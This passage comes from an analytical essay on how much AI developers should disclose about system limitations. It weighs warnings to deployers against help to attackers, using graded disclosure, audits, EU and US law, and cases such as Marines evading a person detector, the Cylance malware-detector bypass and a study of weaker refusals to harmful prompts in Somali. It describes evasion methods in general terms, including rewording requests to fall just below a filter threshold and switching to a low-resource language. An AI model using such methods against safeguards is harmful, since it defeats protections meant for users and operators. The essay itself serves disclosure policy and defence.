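People can learn a system's limits by helping to train it. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* gives a possible example, recalled by Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data.

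On the seventh day, Root challenged the Marines to touch the robot without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. Scharre attributes the result to distributional shift, in which a system receives data unlike the data it learned from. This system had learned to recognise people walking, and the Marines no longer looked like people walking.

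The Marines used no published document, but they had an opportunity to learn the scope of the training data because they had supplied it. A model card might have given a stranger much of the same knowledge in one sentence, such as "The training data show people walking." That sentence hints at a way to make the model fail that requires no technical skill or access to the model, yet a developer might consider it harmless because it describes only the data.

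The story is weaker evidence than it first appears. Task & Purpose does not say that the Marines chose their tactics by thinking about the training data. They may just have tried the disguises that amused them. The test also had no comparison group of Marines who had not taken part in the training. If those Marines would have thought of the box too, keeping the training scope secret would have been pointless. Scharre himself said that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023.

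### What withholding costs the deployer

If an army bought that detector without learning what it was trained on, enemy scouts might find the weakness as quickly as the Marines did, while the soldiers relying on the detector would have no reason to post a sentry beside it. This is the main objection to withholding detail, and it rests on general arguments against secrecy such as Hall and colleagues'. No study seems to have measured how often attackers find an unpublished AI weakness on their own.

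A vague warning only partly solves the problem. A buyer who knows only that the detector "may miss some malicious files" must either send every file to a sandbox, which may be too slow and expensive, or accept an unknown risk. If the buyer knew that the problem was packed files, they could send only those to the sandbox.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a developer withheld the right things. Kale and colleagues note that companies may have little incentive to give independent testers the access they need. They also expect that companies may publish statements too vague to be useful if a law requires disclosure without setting clear standards.

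Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers what the whole field should do. The same question applies to developers who want to withhold their systems' limitations. If all of them did so, buyers could not compare products, and the vendor with the worst system would benefit most.

Even so, the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since Hall and colleagues do not demand every detail either. Withholding a detail is easiest to defend when it would help an attacker but would not change what an honest user does. For instance, the malware vendor could say that its detector fails on packed files without naming the rare packing programs that evade it most reliably. A buyer who sends all packed files to a sandbox does not need those names.

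## The case for giving different readers different detail

Under graded disclosure, a developer gives different readers different amounts of detail about the same limitation. For example, the vendor of a malware detector could tell the public that the detector struggles with concealed code, tell buyers that the problem is packed files, and tell an outside auditor which packing programs defeat it most often.

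This works only if honest users can do without the details that attackers need.

### Open design and closed exploit details

*Blueprints of Trust*, by a team at the open-source software company Red Hat, argues for this approach. It starts from the same history as supporters of full publication do. Early critics of open-source software warned that publishing code would help attackers. In the team's account, openness instead led people to find more flaws and fix them sooner.

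The team wants AI developers to publish a system's design, evaluation methods, governance and general hazards, but to restrict "precise exploit paths and defense triggers" to trusted channels. Its examples of what to restrict are the prompts that testers use to attack a system, instructions for getting around safeguards, and filter thresholds. A filter typically scores each input for how dangerous it looks and blocks anything above a threshold. Someone who knows the threshold and can estimate the scores can reword a request until its score falls just below.

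The team builds this policy into a format it calls the Hazard-Aware System Card, which the developer updates while the system is in service. The card describes the system's components, data origin, purpose and scope. It also lists the hazards the developer found before release, the safeguards against each one, and the problems the current version fixes. Each hazard has an AI Safety Hazard (ASH) identifier, such as ASH-2025-0142, so that people in different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same problem.

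*Blueprints of Trust* illustrates the format with a fictional health chatbot. Users find that it gives dangerously wrong medical advice when they frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company makes a safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and instructs the chatbot to refer people who mention such trends to a professional. It then publishes a new version of the card, with an entry that describes a bypass "via social/pop-culture framing" and links to an internal incident report but omits the questions that worked.

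A deployer can tell from this entry what went wrong and which version fixes it. An attacker can also learn what kind of question fools the old version, which some deployers may still run, and could also get the idea of trying other kinds of framing on the new version.

The example suits the policy because the company has already repaired the failure. When no repair is coming, a general hazard can be hard to separate from an exploit path. For example, "the detector misses packed files" describes both a general hazard and a way to evade the detector.

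The card's hazard log has a similar problem. For each hazard, the team wants the developer to give the probability that it will occur with a given input. A deployer can use these figures to decide where to add safeguards, and an attacker can use them to choose the input most likely to cause a failure.

Red Hat's team also lets each vendor decide how much to disclose, so a vendor could restrict details of an embarrassing failure by calling it an exploit path. Readers can rule this out only if someone independent sees what the vendor has held back.

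### What an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving that job to independent auditors for frontier systems, meaning general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Its central argument is that publication alone cannot justify trust in these systems, because many details about their safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

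The proposed auditors would check a company's claims using non-public information, including the inside of its models, its training processes, its internal records and interviews with staff. The paper suggests several ways to protect this material. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise information too sensitive to share directly, although the summary might leave out a limitation.

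The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full audit report. Everyone else would see a summary or a redacted version. The auditor could comment on the redactions in the public version, for example by writing, "The company has withheld two details about this failure. We have read both, and neither would change what a customer should do." A customer would still have to take the auditor's word for it, but the auditor has less reason than the company to hide a defect.

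How reliable that assurance is depends on the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors depend more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. The paper puts the best current practice at level 1 and considers levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. For now, a company might be able to conceal a limitation from its auditor.

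Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. The paper calls for them to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. It also recommends standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An update to a detector could remove one blind spot and create another, and an auditor's statement about the old version would then mislead buyers of the new one.

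### One limitation at four levels of detail

Deciding who gets which version requires a list of readers, and the European standards body ETSI provides one in its *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025). The list includes AI producers, which develop a system, AI providers, which offer it to others, and AI customers, which use it. AI partners include auditors and the firms that build a system into larger products. AI subjects are people whom the system affects, and the relevant authorities include regulators.

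ETSI recommends tailoring documents to these readers for clarity, since they differ in expertise and in what they use the documents for, and no single file can meet everyone's needs. The same roles can also be used to keep information from attackers, although ETSI does not present tailoring as a way to do this.

One of ETSI's sample cases is about detecting people around construction machinery. A German project collected about 100 videos and 10,000 labelled images of people in varied light, weather and postures. The project has not built a working detector from them, so ETSI documents the data and leaves describing the system for later.

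Suppose a company built a system that stops a wheel loader when a camera on the back recognises a person. The company, its product and all the figures below are invented. In tests, the system often misses people who are crouching, especially when the camera faces a low sun.

For the public, the company writes:

> This detector can miss people near the machine, especially if they are crouching, kneeling or lying down, or if the camera faces bright light. It should not be your only protection, and it is not an intruder alarm.

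The deployer, a construction firm, finds more in its instructions for use:

> In normal daylight, the detector missed 1 in 500 approaches by people standing upright and 1 in 25 by people crouching. When the camera faced a low sun, the detector missed 1 in 4 approaches by people crouching. If anyone works below standing height behind the machine, post a signaller who can stop the driver. Do not reverse towards a low sun while anyone is working there.

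The auditor's file adds:

> Crouching people appear in 3 percent of the training images. The system ignores detections with a confidence score below 0.60. Lowering this threshold to 0.45 would cut the share of crouching people missed in low sun from 25 to 11 percent, but would raise unnecessary stops from 2 to 9 per shift. Management kept the threshold at 0.60. Testers under a patterned sheet reached the machine undetected in 31 of 40 trials.

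The company's own engineers have this note:

> To reproduce the sheet failure, run clips 112 to 151 on model version 3.2. The print file for the pattern is in the same folder. Retraining with 6,000 new images of crouching people starts in March.

The public version is short, but a worker who reads it knows to stay out of the reversing area when kneeling to lay a pipe, and a firm comparing detectors knows to ask for figures on crouching people. A thief who wants to reach a parked loader also learns to crouch, though most thieves would probably do that anyway. The thief benefits only if the site ignores the public version's last sentence and uses the detector as an alarm.

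The deployer can use the figures to plan the work. If a crew crouches behind the loader 20 times a day, the site manager should expect about four missed detections in a five-day week, compared with about one every five weeks if the crew stood upright. In low sun, the system could miss the crouching crew five times a day. The driver may still see them, but these numbers justify paying for a signaller. An attacker who obtained the instructions would learn that low sun makes a crouching person about six times as likely to be missed. That might interest someone who wanted to stage an accident, but it adds little to the public version.

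The auditor can see that the company accepted more missed people in exchange for fewer interruptions, which neither the public version nor the deployer's version reveals. The auditor can also ask whether an ordinary tarpaulin hides a person, or only the unusual pattern on the sheet. A construction firm has little use for the information if only that pattern works. But if tarpaulins work too, workers carrying them are at risk, and the company should warn deployers, which it could do without describing the pattern.

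An attacker who obtained the auditor's file would learn that some patterned sheet works, but would still have to find the right pattern. The threshold would help little without a copy of the system that displays its scores. The engineers' folder would be much more useful because it contains the pattern, ready to print. The engineers need the pattern to reproduce and repair the failure, but people on a building site have no need for it.

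ETSI recommends that the producer keep records much like the engineers' note, including detailed error analysis and stress test results. For customers, it recommends instructions, summaries of capabilities and limitations, and guidance on handling errors. It also gives the example of a customer who relies on a certificate and needs no deep technical knowledge, but the site manager would not know from a certificate alone to post a signaller.

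The people behind the loader are AI subjects. ETSI's guidance for this group mainly covers how a system uses their personal data and how they can withdraw consent. On a building site, they more urgently need to know when the machine will fail to detect them. They may work for a subcontractor that never received the instructions for use, and a visitor may have no employer there. The public version therefore has to mention crouching, even though a shorter statement would give a thief less information.

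### What EU law requires for deployers

The European Union's AI Act requires something close to the deployer's version for high-risk systems. These include AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and AI that performs a safety function in some regulated products. The European Commission's current online text of the rule, *Article 13*, sets out what the provider's instructions for use must contain.

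Under the EU AI Act, the instructions for use of a high-risk system must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance that may affect its accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. They must also cover circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. When appropriate, they must report the system's performance for particular groups of people. Recital 72, part of the act's explanatory introduction, adds that the instructions should include examples of limitations and excluded uses where these would help, in language that deployers can understand.

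Article 13 requires complete information and makes no exception for details that attackers could use. If a provider knew that its detector missed a quarter of crouching people in low sun, the statement "performance may vary with conditions" would therefore probably not satisfy the article. Read literally, the article might also oblige the provider to tell deployers about the patterned sheet that can hide a person from the detector, because the sheet is a known circumstance that affects robustness. It is unclear from the article whether the provider could say only that "certain coverings can hide a person" or would have to describe the pattern.

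Article 13 does not require the provider to publish the instructions or require deployers to keep them secret. A provider that wanted confidentiality would have to seek it in its contracts.

None of this applies yet. Lawmakers had set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for AI in the listed sensitive areas and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. Some deployers may therefore use older systems for years without a legal right to this information.

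Article 13 does not apply directly to the invented loader detector, because the same regulation moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that the article directly covers. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

Authorities can see more of a system's documentation than deployers can. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, can request it from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. If that regulator does not have the documents, it can demand them from the provider or deployer. An equality body could therefore examine a hiring system's error rates without the provider having to publish them.

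### Summaries, delays and redactions

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code also sets different disclosure rules for different readers. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers that sign the code must give their documentation on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. They must give the necessary information to companies that build products on their models within 14 days, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. The code recommends publishing the documentation but does not require it.

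A further chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), these providers give the AI Office unredacted reports on their models' risks and safeguards. They also publish summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would make the safeguards less effective if published.

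A reader of the summary may not know which of these reasons explains a gap, but the AI Office can check, because it has the full report.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), controls when manufacturers disclose information as well as to whom. It sets security rules for most software and connected devices, whether or not they use AI. Manufacturers must tell users about any known or foreseeable circumstance that may create significant cybersecurity risks. After releasing a fix for a vulnerability, they must also publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and what users should do. If they can justify a delay, they may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix.

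The delay works because publishing becomes less dangerous as users install the repair. If the loader company retrained its detector and every site installed the new version, the company could safely describe the old blind spot. But as with coordinated disclosure, a rule about when to publish cannot determine how much to say about a limitation that nobody will repair.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, comes closest to regulating redaction. When developers release a new model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But the published version must describe the character of each redaction and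 justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Developers must keep the removed information for five years.

Under a rule like this, the loader company might write, "We have removed the design of a covering that hides people from the detector, because readers could copy it." Customers and attackers would then know that the gap concerned security and that the covering exists, and attackers might start looking for it. The clause "as far as the reason for secrecy allows" lets a developer say less in such a case, but a developer could also use it to hide something embarrassing.

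New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions". State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

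Rules on redaction apply only to information that a developer has written down and then removed, so a developer can avoid them by writing vaguely in the first place. For instance, Anthropic's Opus 5 card has one sentence about languages. Someone planning to offer customer service in Finnish cannot tell from it whether the company has measured the model's Finnish, let alone whether it considers the result too sensitive to publish. Article 13 addresses vagueness more directly by requiring complete information, but only for deployers of high-risk systems.

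### Leaks

Graded disclosure assumes that restricted documents stay with their intended readers. This becomes less likely as the number of readers grows. Suppose that 500 construction firms receive the deployer's instructions, and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of letting them out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy escapes within a year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

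or more than 99 percent. If three auditors hold a document and each is equally careful, the chance is about 3 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured how often deployers' AI documents leak.

The loader's instructions would also spread through ordinary, careful use. A site manager has to explain the blind spot to drivers, signallers, subcontractors and temporary workers, some of whom will move to other sites. If the manager kept the instructions secret, the warning would not protect anyone.

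A developer should therefore write the deployer's version on the assumption that attackers will eventually read it. Restricting access may still delay attackers and deter casual ones. Details that attackers could use to do serious harm should go only to the auditor and the engineers, a group small enough to keep them secret. The loader company follows this rule by giving its deployers the miss rates but not the pattern.

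Automation creates another route for leaks. Red Hat's team wants software to fill in the Hazard-Aware System Card whenever the developer builds a new version, because engineers might otherwise neglect it. The software would collect information from several sources, including the system's filter settings, such as their thresholds. The team also imagines programs fetching cards from public internet addresses to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. Yet in the same paper, the team proposes restricting details such as thresholds to trusted channels.

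The developer could give different readers different detail by keeping all the information in one file, marking each field with the readers who may see it, and producing a separate card for each group. If a threshold were marked wrongly, it could be published to everyone, and people could keep copies after the developer corrected the mistake. Still, cards made from one file would be less likely to contradict each other than four documents that different people maintain by hand.

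### Attackers who are customers

An attacker may not need a leak, since anyone who can buy or rent the loader can read its instructions and test the detector in an empty yard. A criminal can subscribe to a malware detector and receive the buyer's documentation. The attacker may also work for a legitimate customer.

Restricting information to customers works best when access is expensive compared with what an attacker would gain, or when the developer has few customers and can check who they are. A thief is unlikely to rent a loader to learn how to approach it, but a criminal group that attacks thousands of companies can easily afford a software subscription. An army that buys a detector for its patrols can keep the manual from the public more easily than the maker of a popular phone app can.

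Giving different readers different detail hardly works for models that anyone can download. According to *Blueprints of Trust*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025. A developer who publishes a model there may never learn who deploys it, so the developer has to make public whatever deployers need to know about a limitation and can restrict only the remaining details. Anyone who downloads the model can also run as many tests as they like without anyone noticing.

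Auditors are easier to vet because there are fewer of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation programme and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It also notes that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and firms that test their security by trying to break in. These arrangements show that companies will trust carefully chosen outsiders under contract, but they are weaker evidence about sharing with thousands of customers.

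### Warnings that are too vague to use

Making the deployer's version as general as the public one would make it less useful, though a developer may be tempted to do so if the deployer's version is likely to leak anyway. Given a vague warning, the site manager has to take precautions everywhere, like the malware buyer who does not know about packing. A manager told that "the detector may miss people in some conditions" has reason to keep a signaller behind the loader all day, while one told that "the detector may miss people who are crouching" can use the signaller only when someone is laying pipes.

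Red Hat's team makes a similar point about models with outdated knowledge. Users can send answers on the affected subjects to a person for review, but only if the card identifies those subjects.

A developer can therefore give each reader the details that reader can act on. Workers can see whether they are crouching and whether the sun is low, so the public version should mention posture and light. Site managers can use the miss rates because they can schedule work and hire signallers. They cannot change the confidence threshold, so they lose little if the company withholds it, provided an auditor has examined the choice. Readers may still not act on a clear warning.

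Graded disclosure withholds the threshold and the pattern for the loader, but it withholds much less for the malware detector, because every buyer needs to know that packed files are the problem. Criminals can be buyers, so a separate version for the public would protect almost nothing. The method is most useful for a limitation like the loader's, where a person can avoid an accident without knowing the easiest way to cause one.

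## Do limitation statements tell attackers something new?

A limitation statement can prevent some accidental failures and add some induced ones. A developer can estimate each effect by multiplying four quantities:

accidental harm averted = uses × chance of the failure condition × share avoided thanks to the statement × harm per failure

induced harm added = attackers × rise in their chance of finding the failure × attacks each makes before repair × harm per attack

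Suppose customers use a system 100,000 times a year, and the failure condition arises in 1 percent of those uses. Suppose also that the limitation statement leads users to avoid 20 percent of the resulting failures, each of which would have cost $500. The statement then prevents 100,000 × 1% × 20% × $500 = $100,000 of accidental harm a year.

Meanwhile, 50 people want to attack the system. The statement raises each one's chance of finding the failure by 10 percentage points. Each person who finds it attacks twice before the developer repairs it, and each attack does $5,000 of damage. The statement therefore adds 50 × 10% × 2 × $5,000 = $50,000 of induced harm, so the developer should publish.

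If each attacker carried out ten attacks before the repair, the induced harm would be $250,000, and the developer should withhold the detail. The number of attacks depends on how quickly the developer can repair the failure, and the share of failures avoided depends on whether users follow the warning.

The rise in the attackers' chance is their chance of finding the failure with the statement minus their chance without it. If they would all have found it anyway, the rise is zero and the statement adds no induced harm, however damaging the attacks are. In the example, the two harms are equal at a rise of 20 percentage points with two attacks each, but at only 4 points with ten attacks each, so a developer who expects many attacks needs a fairly exact estimate of the rise.

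The formula leaves out some effects. A statement can increase the number of attackers by attracting people who had not thought of attacking the system, a risk Bostrom called an attention hazard. It can also save attackers time. Someone who would have found the failure in March might learn of it in January and have two more months to exploit it.

### What attackers could find by themselves

Attackers find a failure more easily when they have few conditions to try and can try most of them. Suppose that one of N conditions makes a system fail, and that an attacker will try k of them, in random order, before giving up. Without the statement, the attacker's chance of finding the right one is k/N. If the statement names the condition, an attacker who reads it is certain to know. When a share a of the attackers read it, the average rise is

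rise = a × (1 − k/N)

A limitation statement helps attackers more when they can make fewer attempts. Suppose only one of 50 ways of concealing a program gets past a malware detector. A criminal who subscribes to the detector might test 45 of them in an afternoon, which gives a 90 percent chance of finding the one that works. A vendor's statement that named it would raise that chance by only 10 points. A thief who wants to reach a parked wheel loader may get one attempt before a guard comes. If only one of 50 possible disguises works, the thief's chance is 2 percent, and a statement that named the right disguise would raise it by 98 points.

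A criminal testing malware against a detector can make many attempts because the tests take few resources, are private, and produce a clear result. A job applicant trying to fool a hiring system may wait weeks for a reply that gives no reason, and cannot easily apply again with a different CV. An attacker may therefore learn more from a limitation statement about a hiring system than from an equally specific one about a malware detector.

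Automation lets an attacker try more conditions than anyone would have the patience to test by hand. In one exercise in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, a Microsoft team set out to use a program that kept altering an image to make a model misclassify it. Automation helps less if the developer limits the number of queries or watches for suspicious ones.

The formula also assumes that attackers are equally likely to guess any condition, but in practice they try the obvious ones first. Somebody who wants to fool a camera will think of darkness before a patterned sheet, so a statement about dim light adds less than k/N implies.

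### The warning on OxyContin's label

Outside AI, a US government body has considered whether a safety warning taught people to misuse a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller OxyContin in 1995. Its tablets release the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, so each can hold more of the drug than an ordinary tablet. According to the label, patients should swallow the tablets whole, because breaking, chewing or crushing them "could lead to the rapid release and absorption of a potentially toxic dose".

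Without that warning, a patient who had trouble swallowing might have crushed a tablet and taken far too much at once. But the warning, like the line about packed files, described a failure and how to cause it. GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that the warning "may have inadvertently alerted abusers to a possible method for misusing the drug".

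FDA officials told GAO that neither they nor other experts had expected crushing to become a widespread form of abuse. The warning against crushing was customary for slow-release medicines. The FDA had even thought slow release would make the drug less attractive to abusers, and the original label said that OxyContin had a lower potential for abuse than other oxycodone products. GAO listed that claim, too, among the factors that may have contributed to the problem.

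The evidence that the warning taught anyone to crush tablets is weak. To learn what had contributed to the abuse, GAO interviewed officials from the FDA, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, as well as doctors who prescribed the drug. None of them were well placed to know where abusers got the idea. DEA officials said the slow-release design was easy to defeat, so abusers could have worked out the method themselves or heard about it from each other. Purdue thought GAO should have added the media to its list of causes.

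Prescriptions also grew from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2002, and some of the areas with the earliest problems already had a history of prescription drug abuse. Even if abuse had risen sharply after the warning appeared, the greater supply might have caused the increase. GAO tried to compare the drug's availability with where people abused it, but could not, because the data on abuse were not reliable, comprehensive or timely.

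Other slow-release drugs carried similar warnings, so comparing them might have shown whether the wording mattered, but the federal databases generally did not identify drugs by brand.

In July 2001, after reports of addiction, overdose and death, the FDA moved the instruction not to crush the tablets into a black box, its most serious form of warning. It also changed "could lead to" to "leads to" and "potentially toxic" to "potentially fatal", and added a section telling doctors and pharmacists to watch for misuse.

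Press reports had already described how abusers crushed the tablets, so abusers can have learned little from the stronger warning, but patients still needed it. If the original warning made abusers more likely to discover the method, most of that effect had probably disappeared by 2001. Similarly, AI developers could reconsider withholding a limitation once they know attackers are exploiting it, because by then secrecy mainly keeps the information from honest users.

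The FDA could have protected patients by printing "swallow tablets whole" without explaining why. Abusers would have learned less, but patients who don't know why an instruction matters have less reason to follow it.

### Cylance's malware detector

In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found a string of characters that made malicious files look harmless to a malware detector sold by Cylance. According to MITRE, which recorded the case in ATLAS, the researchers began by reading public information about the detector, including Cylance's talks and patents.

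They then tested the product itself. They turned on a detailed logging mode, which showed how the detector scored files, and worked out which features of a file improved its score. They also discovered a second model that could overrule the main one. They used this knowledge to build malicious files that the detector accepted.

The reading probably helped the researchers understand what they saw in the logs. But MITRE attributes the discovery of the second model to the testing, and does not estimate how much time the talks and patents saved. The testing was the most useful part, and an attacker without access to the product could not have done it, however much they had read.

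Cylance could not have revealed this weakness in a limitation statement before Skylight did. It learned of the problem on July 18, the day Skylight published its findings, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which publicises security flaws.

Skylight's publication did tell attackers something new. Finding the flaw had taken experts with access to the product, and most attackers had little chance of finding it on their own. The published method reportedly worked on about 85 percent of the malicious files tested, compared with 50 percent in Cylance's own tests. The CERT Coordination Center judged that exploiting the flaw would take little effort at either rate, and that even unsophisticated attackers could do it. Cylance distributed a patch within three days, which limited how long attackers could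 use the method.

In another ATLAS case, the attack also relied partly on reading and partly on testing. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used published papers to identify the data and model designs behind online translation services, including Google Translate. They sent the services sentences to translate and trained a copy on the results. Then they searched the copy for inputs that caused bad translations, and some of these also fooled the real services.

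In both cases the documents described how a system worked, and the researchers had to run tests to find out where it failed. A limitation statement can save an attacker that step. The two cases show that skilled people can manage without such a statement, but it may help less skilled attackers more than these cases suggest.

The mix of attackers can change the result of the harm comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of the 50 attackers are skilled. They would find the failure 90 percent of the time without the statement and always with it. The other 40 would find it 2 percent of the time without the statement and 30 percent of the time with it, since many would still not read it or not know how to use it. The average rise is

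(10 × 10 + 40 × 28) / 50 = 24.4 points

With two attacks each and $5,000 of damage per attack, the induced harm is $122,000, more than the $100,000 of accidental harm averted. The unskilled attackers cause almost all of the induced harm. If they did only $3,000 of damage per attack, the total would fall to $77,200 and publication would again be the better choice.

### Languages outside the supported list

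Some limitations take almost no skill to discover. Many developers list the languages their model supports and warn against using it in others. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, for example, names ten languages in which the models perform strongly and 13 more that the company has evaluated less rigorously. The models sometimes answer in other languages, but their output there is "unlikely to be reliable".

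Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* card excludes use in any language that it does not list as supported. Meta supports 12 languages for text and allows developers to train the models further for others, subject to its licence.

A model card can describe a model's languages without stating its limits. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, an August 2026 card from meta-models for a model that people can run on their own computers, says that Meta trained the model on data from more than 100 languages. This does not show that the model works well in all of them, or that it refuses harmful requests equally often in each.

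An attacker learns very little from a list of supported languages. Anyone can type a question in Somali and read the answer without knowing how the model works. Researchers had already reported that translating a harmful request into a language with little training data could get it past a model's safeguards. Developers also have a commercial reason to publish the list, since customers want to know whether a product supports their language.

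In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) measured the size of this effect in four small models that run on an ordinary computer. He gave each model 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali, which he had checked as a native speaker. He used no tricks to get around the safeguards. He also instructed each model, in English, to be helpful, harmless and honest. Another AI model sorted the answers into refusals, answers that complied at least partly, and unclear answers, which were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language.

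| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Complied in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 91 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 81 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 71 | 4 |

All four models refused much less often in Somali. Aya-23-8B, whose developer does not list Somali among its 23 supported languages, refused only 5 of the 100 requests. But it complied with only 4, compared with 17 in English, and its other 91 answers were unclear, so an attacker could mistake the low refusal rate for an opportunity.

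The four models together gave 21 compliant answers in English and 30 in Somali. Dahir read the 30 Somali answers and found that only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma-2-9B. The others included short assertions, badly broken Somali, and technical text that mixed languages. An attacker who switched from English to Somali would mostly have received nonsense instead of a refusal.

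Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali, and these often got nonsense too. Gemma-2-9B gave helpful answers to 32 percent, and none of the others managed more than 2 percent. Aya-23-8B refused 34 percent. A warning that Somali is unsupported would therefore be very useful to a company planning a Somali help line, but it would tell an attacker little that they couldn't learn in a minute.

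These results may not hold for larger models, because the four tested were small and three of them ran in heavily compressed form. A model with better Somali might recognise and refuse more harmful requests, but when it failed to refuse, its answers would be more useful to an attacker. Dahir also labelled the harmless answers and spot-checked the AI judge by himself.

Other tests in 2026 found smaller or less certain differences. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The gap depended on the type of harm, with protection weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations.

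*AfriGuard* (2026) compared how often models refused prompts in ten African languages and in English translation. With one automated evaluator, refusal rates for unsafe prompts were low in most of the African languages, sometimes higher in Amharic and Swahili, and higher in English. With the researchers' own evaluator, the rates in the African languages were higher. The researchers suggest that their evaluator may have performed better partly because it could read longer texts without cutting them off. A developer who published the first set of rates might therefore have overstated the models' weakness.

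Refusal rates for each language would be more useful to an attacker than a list of supported languages. To measure these rates independently, an attacker might send ten harmful requests in each of 50 languages, 500 in all. The provider of a hosted model could notice the requests and close the account, but nobody would notice if the attacker ran a downloaded model. Publishing the rates would therefore save attackers more trouble with hosted models than with downloaded ones. Dahir published the refusal rates and made his test requests available, but kept the models' answers private because some might be harmful.

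The language also restricts what an attacker can do with the failure. A spammer may get past an English-language filter by writing in Finnish, but only readers of Finnish will understand the message. The gap is serious on a platform with many Finnish users, and its operators need to know about it at least as much as the spammer does.

### The search for a documented attack

The clearest evidence that limitation statements help attackers would be a case of an attacker using one. A check of about half the cases in ATLAS, most of them read only in summary, found no attacker who had used a developer's own limitation statement. The check was too small to rule out such attacks.

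MITRE also grades the techniques in its catalogue by how firmly they are established. It labels the search for public technical documents "Demonstrated" and uses "Realized" for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. The Cylance and translation cases fit this pattern, since both were exercises by researchers. Researchers publish their methods as part of their work, which criminals rarely do.

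Records of real attacks often leave out how the attacker got the idea. In one case, two people in China defeated a tax office's face recognition system and used the access to run an invoice fraud worth $77 million. MITRE divides the attack into eight steps, starting with the purchase of personal information and face photographs on a black market. None of the steps covers how the two learned that the system could be fooled. They might have read about the weakness, found it by testing the system, or heard about it from the seller.

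Even after an attacker is caught, it may be unclear whether he learned anything new from a published limitation. An American who wore wigs to get false identities past a verification service received at least $3.4 million in unemployment payments before he was arrested and later sent to prison. MITRE's summary describes the forged licences and matching photographs, but not how he came to expect the service to accept them.

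Reading a public document also leaves no useful trace. A developer may be able to count visits to a model card, but almost all the visitors will be customers, researchers and journalists. An attacker can read a copy on another site or ask a chatbot to summarise it. When a packed file gets past a malware detector, the attack looks the same whether the attacker learned about packing from the vendor, a textbook or another criminal.

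Victims will often not recognise an attack, because an induced failure can look exactly like an accidental one. If an applicant smiles throughout a video interview because a model card explains how the software works, the employer sees a cheerful applicant, and a teacher sees only a short text when a student keeps it short to confuse a detector. Many such attacks will never appear in a catalogue of attacks.

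A developer that hosts its own model could look for indirect evidence by recording how often a failure condition occurs in the inputs before and after it publishes the limitation. Suppose 1 in 1,000 files sent to a detector are packed with a certain rare program, and the share rises to 1 in 50 in the month after publication. This would suggest that someone had read the statement, though some of the new files would probably come from customers checking whether the warning was true. The developer would have to examine the files, or compare the increase with any change in the use of packers it had not named.

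### Measuring the rise before publication

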